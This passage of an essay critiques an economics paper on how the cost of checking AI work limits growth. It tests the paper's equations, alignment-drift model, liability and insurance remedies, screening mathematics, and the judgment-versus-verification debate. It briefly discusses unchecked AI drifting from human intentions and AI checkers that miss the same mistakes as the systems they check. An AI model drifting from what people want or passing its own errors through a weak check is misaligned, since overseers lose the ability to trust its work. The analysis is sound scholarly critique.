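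Finally, firms may leave work unchecked because other people bear most of the damage. Suppose checking an item costs 10 and catches every error, 5% of items are bad, and each bad item does 1,000 in damage. Skipping the check saves the firm 10 but causes an expected 50 in damage. A firm that bears only a tenth of the damage expects to lose 5, so it skips the check. It would check if it bore more than 20% of the damage. Catalini and colleagues therefore recommend strict liability, compulsory insurance and records that outsiders can audit.

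Firms that check their work carefully may also be unable to charge for the checking. *Post-AGI Economies* (2026) describes this as a case of the economist George Akerlof's hidden-quality problem. Suppose a carefully checked report costs 60 to produce and is worth 100 to a buyer, while an unchecked one costs 1 and is worth nothing. If AI can write a convincing certificate for either, and half of the reports on offer are checked, buyers will pay at most 50 for any of them. The careful producers lose money and leave the market, leaving only worthless reports.

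Catalini and colleagues expect firms to respond by selling guaranteed results. Murray reports in *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify its outputs* that Catalini calls this "liability as a service". If they are right, customers should pay more for AI work that comes with a guarantee, and insurers should charge less to cover work that someone has checked. A guarantee doesn't remove the need to check, because the insurer still has to estimate how often the work fails. That is hardest for tasks like the ten-year strategy, where claims would arrive years after the policy was sold.

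They also recommend cryptographic records of which model did a piece of work, with what data and with whose approval. Such records would make certificates harder to fake, but they show where the work came from and not whether it is right. (Catalini founded MIT's Cryptoeconomics Lab and helped create Diem, a digital currency project, so this is a remedy he has long worked on.)

### Testing the equations

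In the newsletter *Import AI 447*, Anthropic co-founder Clark praises the paper's ideas but wonders whether it is partly "theory slop". Clark suspects that AI wrote some of the text, and thinks the economic theory is there more for show than to support the argument. A couple of people Clark spoke to agreed, though Clark adds that there is no real way to know. The paper's acknowledgments list four AI models that helped with the manuscript. But readers can test the equations without knowing who wrote them, and several of the equations don't support the paper's conclusions.

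The measurability gap isn't the share of tasks that firms automate and can't afford to check. Suppose AI can cheaply do 60% of tasks and people can afford to check 60%, but only 30% of tasks are in both groups. The gap is then zero, although 30% of all tasks, or half of the automated ones, go unchecked. If both figures stay at 60%, the overlap can range from 20% to 60%, and the unchecked share from 40% to zero.

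Catalini and colleagues acknowledge that the gap can even be negative, and that the unchecked share is really *m*<sub>A</sub> − *s*<sub>v</sub>. They use the gap anyway because the two become equal once AI can do every task. But the choice affects their results before then. In the model, how well AI follows human intentions settles at

*T* / (*T* + *η* × gap),

where *T* is the human time spent on steering and checking, *η* is how quickly unchecked AI drifts away from what people want, and a negative gap counts as zero. A result of 1 means perfect alignment. In the example, the gap is zero, so the model predicts perfectly aligned AI and no damage while half of the automated tasks go unchecked. If one uses the unchecked share of 0.3 instead, with *T* = 0.3 and *η* = 1, alignment settles at 0.5.

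This is easy to correct, and doing so makes the overlap between the two groups the most important quantity in the model. There are reasons to expect a large overlap. If Jason Wei is right that AI learns a task more easily when its results are easy to check, the tasks that AI can do will tend to be the ones people can check. The economist Daron Acemoglu, whom Catalini and colleagues cite, similarly argues that tasks without an objective measure of success are hard to automate. But an AI system can write a plausible ten-year strategy without being good at strategy, and a firm might use it anyway. The runaway risk zone may therefore consist largely of tasks that AI only appears to do well.

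The formula for the cost of checking has problems too. It depends on the feedback delay but not on the amount of work in a check, so it gives the same cost for checking a report with 80 claims as for one with 10 if their mistakes take equally long to come to light. It also includes the expert's wage for the whole delay. Catalini and colleagues justify this by saying the expert remains responsible until the outcome is known. But an investor can be responsible for twenty investments at once, so waiting seven years for one result doesn't cost seven years' salary.

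A more serious problem is that the paper's model doesn't support its main claim, that economic value is "strictly capped by society's verification bandwidth". The verifiable share is the share of *kinds* of task that are practical for people to check, so it doesn't fall when the number of items rises. If AI does a hundred times as much work at the same verifiable share, the amount of checked work in the model also rises a hundredfold, with no increase in the time required to check it.

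The formula for output doesn't impose a cap either. It multiplies human steering and checking, raised to the power 1 − *α*, by routine work (including checked AI work), raised to the power *α*. If *α* is 0.5 and the checkers' contribution stays the same, a hundredfold increase in routine work makes effective labor ten times as large, and further increases keep adding to it. The formula used earlier for Demirer and colleagues' study of programmers does have a cap, because even unlimited coding raised output by only 26%. Unchecked and misaligned AI work also slows growth in Catalini and colleagues' model, because it uses up capital. They write that checkers will have to resort to sampling as AI output grows, but their core equations don't limit how many items people can check.

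The human bottleneck is also partly true by definition. In the model, steering and checking count as human work only if nobody can reduce them to a measurement. Once a computer can do a check, such as running a test on a program, it counts as execution, the kind of work AI does. Any checking that remains is therefore human, however little there is. For example, when Lean's kernel confirms a proof in minutes, that counts as execution, and the only checking left is reading the formal statement.

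A testable version of the claim would predict something measurable, such as a rise in the share of working hours that people spend checking AI output. Catalini and colleagues don't calibrate the model to data, so it gives no estimate of how many tasks are in each zone or when checking will start to limit growth. They give several examples of hidden risk, including the 2010 "flash crash", in which automated trading contributed to a sudden collapse in share prices. These examples show that automated systems can fail in ways nobody foresaw, but not that the cost of checking allowed the failures.

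### Whether AI can do the checking

If AI could check AI, the cost of checking would fall along with the cost of computing. Catalini and colleagues allow for this in one equation, where a firm uses the cheaper of a human check and an AI check. But they call AI checking a tempting shortcut, because a checker trained on much the same data as the producer is likely to accept the same plausible mistakes. Firms would see more work pass, become more confident and use more AI, while the mistakes that both systems miss would spread. Models trained on other models' output might also drift further from what people want with each generation.

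To represent shared mistakes, they multiply the speed of drift by a penalty that they assume is much larger than 1. They don't estimate it, although the conclusion depends on it. The experiments with AI judges described earlier support the concern, but in those experiments judges from other model families shared fewer of the producer's errors, so the penalty should depend on which checker a firm uses.

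The equation also doesn't give the paper's intended result. It multiplies the penalty by the measurability gap, which cheap AI checks reduce. If they reduce the gap to zero, the drift is zero however large the penalty is. The paper's conclusion follows only if the gap in this equation still counts only human checks.

When a task is too expensive for people to check, the alternative to an AI check is no check. Suppose a firm uses 1,000 AI-written items without checking them, and 5% are bad. Then 50 bad items get through. An AI check that catches half of them leaves 25, but if the firm feels safe enough to use three times as many items, 75 get through. AI checking does more harm than no checking here only if it leads the firm to more than double its use of AI, and even then the firm also gets many more good items. False confidence is therefore most dangerous where a single bad item can do great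 damage.

The opposing view is that AI will eventually do the remaining human work, including the checking. Catalini and colleagues discuss a model by the economist Pascual Restrepo in which AI eventually does every task essential for growth. The economy then grows with computing power, and human work is no longer needed to raise living standards. Catalini and colleagues reply that the model leaves out the damage from unchecked AI work.

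Part of the disagreement is about how fast checking costs fall. MIT Sloan's *In tomorrow’s AI economy, what’s the role of humans?* (2026), a press release about the paper, says biology fixes the time a person needs to check AI work. That claim is too strong even by the paper's own formula, in which faster feedback makes checking cheaper. In the interview with Farsight, Catalini compares good monitoring tools to a cockpit, which reduces a complicated machine to a few signals a pilot can follow. For some results, proof checkers have already replaced months of refereeing with minutes of computing.

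Checking can become the bottleneck even while it gets cheaper. Suppose producing an item and checking it each cost 10 today, and the cost of producing falls by 50% a year while the cost of checking falls by 20%. After five years, producing costs 0.3 and checking costs 3.3. Checking now makes up 91% of the total cost, up from half, but the same money pays for more than five times as many checked items. The amount of work that people can rely on can therefore grow rapidly even as the cost gap widens.

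### Getting more out of each check

A limit on the number of checks, which the economic model lacks, is the starting point of two mathematical results. In the model of AI discovery by Avestimehr and colleagues, a system has a fixed budget for each round and checks every candidate it produces. As long as repeated finds within a round are rare, the expected number of new discoveries is about

budget / (*g* + *v*) × *r* × *M*,

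where *g* and *v* are the costs of producing and checking a candidate, *r* is the chance that a valid discovery passes the check, and *M* is the share of candidates that are both valid and new. When *v* is much larger than *g*, discovery depends almost entirely on how many checks the budget allows.

As in the first section's formula, doubling *M* by looking in a better place then helps about as much as halving *v*, the resources needed for checking.

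Choosing where to search becomes more important over time, because the system keeps repeating earlier discoveries. Avestimehr and colleagues show that, even with a perfect check, if some discoveries are much easier to reach than others, the number of attempts needed for *D* different discoveries can grow in proportion to *D*<sup>*α*</sup>, with *α* above 1. If *α* is 1.5, twice as many discoveries take 2.8 times as many attempts. They recommend that human experts redirect the search when new discoveries become rare, but concentrate on checking where no reliable formal check exists.

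The other result is about choosing what to check. Avestimehr and colleagues' formula assumes that every candidate gets a full check, but an editor can skim a thousand abstracts and read only a few papers closely. Lei You (2026), in *Epistemic Throughput*, calculates how much this kind of cheap screening can help. Suppose someone screens *N* candidates and fully checks *k* of them, and a share *p* of all candidates is useful. The share of checked candidates that turn out to be useful is then at most about

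*p* + 0.59 √(*JN*/*k*),

and it can't exceed 1. *J* is the amount of information, in bits, that the screening result gives about whether a candidate is useful. If *J* is zero, screening doesn't help, and the checker does no better than by choosing at random. Otherwise, screening four times as many candidates doubles the second term, so even a poor screen can make scarce checks go further.

That is an upper limit, and actual screens can fall well short of it. Suppose the imperfect check from the first section, which passes 90% of good items and 10% of bad ones, is used as a cheap screen when 5% of candidates are good. Screening about 714 candidates yields 100 that pass. Of these, 32 are good, compared with 5 out of 100 without screening and up to 58 under the formula. Screening more candidates wouldn't raise the share of good ones, because a pass-or-fail screen doesn't rank the candidates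 that pass.

A screen that gives scores can do better, because the checker can pick the highest-scoring candidates. How much better depends on whether a few candidates stand out. You's results for weak screens show that if the scores follow a bell curve, raising the ratio of screened to checked candidates from 10 to 1,000 slightly less than doubles the benefit of screening. If extreme scores are much more common, the benefit can keep growing as a power of that ratio. You's suggested test is therefore to double the number of screened candidates and see whether the best few get noticeably better.

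The calculation assumes that nobody is trying to fool the screen and that candidates are largely independent. Employers on Freelancer.com used written proposals as an easy way to screen applicants, but the proposals stopped predicting good work once AI could write them. Screening also helps only people who can do without the candidates it rejects. A funder looking for a few good ideas can discard 95% of what it receives, but a hospital that uses AI to write every discharge letter needs all of the letters to be right.

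### Judgment as the rival bottleneck

The economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb propose a different scarce human input, judgment. As Catalini and colleagues summarize their work, AI replaces the effort and skill of carrying out an idea but makes human judgment more valuable. The three economists distinguish opportunity judgment, which is seeing where something could be improved, from payoff judgment, which includes knowing what to do in a given situation and recognizing a good result. In their model, better AI tools make flexible human judgment more valuable and full automation less likely.

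Catalini and colleagues reply that AI will learn both kinds of judgment. They also argue that recognizing good work is different from being able to rely on it at scale. A manager may be able to judge one AI agent's work but not have time to judge the work of a hundred. The manager also can't hand the job to software if nobody can write down what makes the work good.

The two positions overlap, since recognizing a good result is part of checking, but they differ more clearly over opportunity judgment. A firm that gets fast and reliable checks for free should produce much more of value if checking is the bottleneck, but it will mostly produce correct work that nobody needed if the bottleneck is opportunity judgment.

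Catalini's confidence that AI will learn judgment also weakens the case for checking as a lasting bottleneck. In the interview with Farsight, he dismisses people's claims that their taste or judgment will protect their work from AI as "mostly cope", because AI keeps making more things measurable. If AI can turn a senior lawyer's judgment into data, it can presumably do the same with how the lawyer checks a contract. Catalini makes exceptions for frontier research, for work that depends on social agreement, such as politics, and for deciding what is worth caring about. At least the last of these is closer to judgment than to checking.

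Formal mathematics comes closest to showing which bottleneck remains when checking takes almost no effort. People still have to read the formal statements, but the rest of their work is mostly understanding the proofs and deciding which theorems are worth having. In most other fields, checking still takes a lot of work, so checking and judgment can be scarce at the same time.
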